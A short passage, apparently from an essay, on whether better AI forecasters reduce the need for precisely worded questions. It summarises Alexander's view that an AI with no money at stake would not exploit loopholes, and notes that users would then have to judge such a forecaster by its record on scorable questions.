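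Better AI forecasters might reduce the need for exact questions. Alexander argues that people can just tell an AI forecaster what they mean, even when nobody could ever grade the answer, because it has no money at stake and no reason to exploit loopholes in the wording. That would make forecasts easier to get, but users couldn't check the answers directly. They would have to judge the AI by its record on other questions worded precisely enough to score.
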